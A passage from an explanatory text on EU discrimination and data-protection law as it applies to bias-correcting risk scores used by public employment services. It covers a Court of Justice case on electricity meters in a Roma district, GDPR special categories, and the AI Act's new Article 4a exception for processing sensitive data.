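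The legal status of blind rules is less certain. In a 2015 case, an electricity company in Bulgaria had installed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained, and the Court of Justice held that she too could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. It added that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents.

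The ten type A men in the example are in a similar position to the shopkeeper, since the blind rule lowers their scores because of the women who share their record. A court could therefore treat the rule as direct discrimination. Defenders of the rule can reply that the company's practice stigmatised a whole district, whereas the formula is meant to give both sexes equal access. Even if a court accepted this, the rule could still be indirect discrimination. The agency would then have to show that equal shares are a legitimate aim and that it could not achieve them in a less harmful way.

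### Sensitive data and the AI Act

An agency also needs permission to use personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person (quoted in Council of European Dentists, 2026).

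Sex and nationality are not on the list of specially protected data, so an employment service can use them to build and test an adjustment under the ordinary rules, which require a legal basis and a clear purpose. For sex, equal-treatment law is a bigger obstacle to separate cut-offs than data-protection law. An agency that wants to correct for ethnic origin faces obstacles under both.

The EU's AI Act provides an exception for correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, mainly the companies and agencies that develop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. An employment service that buys its model can now rely on the exception. One reason the regulation gives for the change is that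 risk-scoring tools can keep some groups from public services. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data only in exceptional cases, and only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, such as pseudonymisation.
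- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The National Law Review reported that EU data-protection authorities had asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the permission narrow. For organisations outside the original exception, the bias must also be likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require these organisations to look for bias.

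These conditions suit a group-blind formula better than a group-aware one. An agency can use ethnic origin to fit a blind formula and then delete the data. Separate cut-offs and quantile adjustment would require the ethnic origin of every new job seeker for as long as the agency uses these methods. The agency would struggle to show that processing this data is strictly necessary if a blind formula could correct the same bias.

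Blind formulas also raise legal difficulties, because the agency may have to estimate the probability that a person belongs to an ethnic group in order to decide a case. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic can count as sensitive. An agency might avoid storing such estimates by building them into a single formula for the adjusted score, but a court could still ask what the formula infers about people.

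Deletion also makes later checks harder. The mix of people who register changes over time, so an agency would have to justify collecting data on ethnic origin again to find out whether its formula still works. Article 4a also bans sharing sensitive data, so an agency could not simply send its records of ethnic origin to an outside company and ask it to build the model that estimates group membership.
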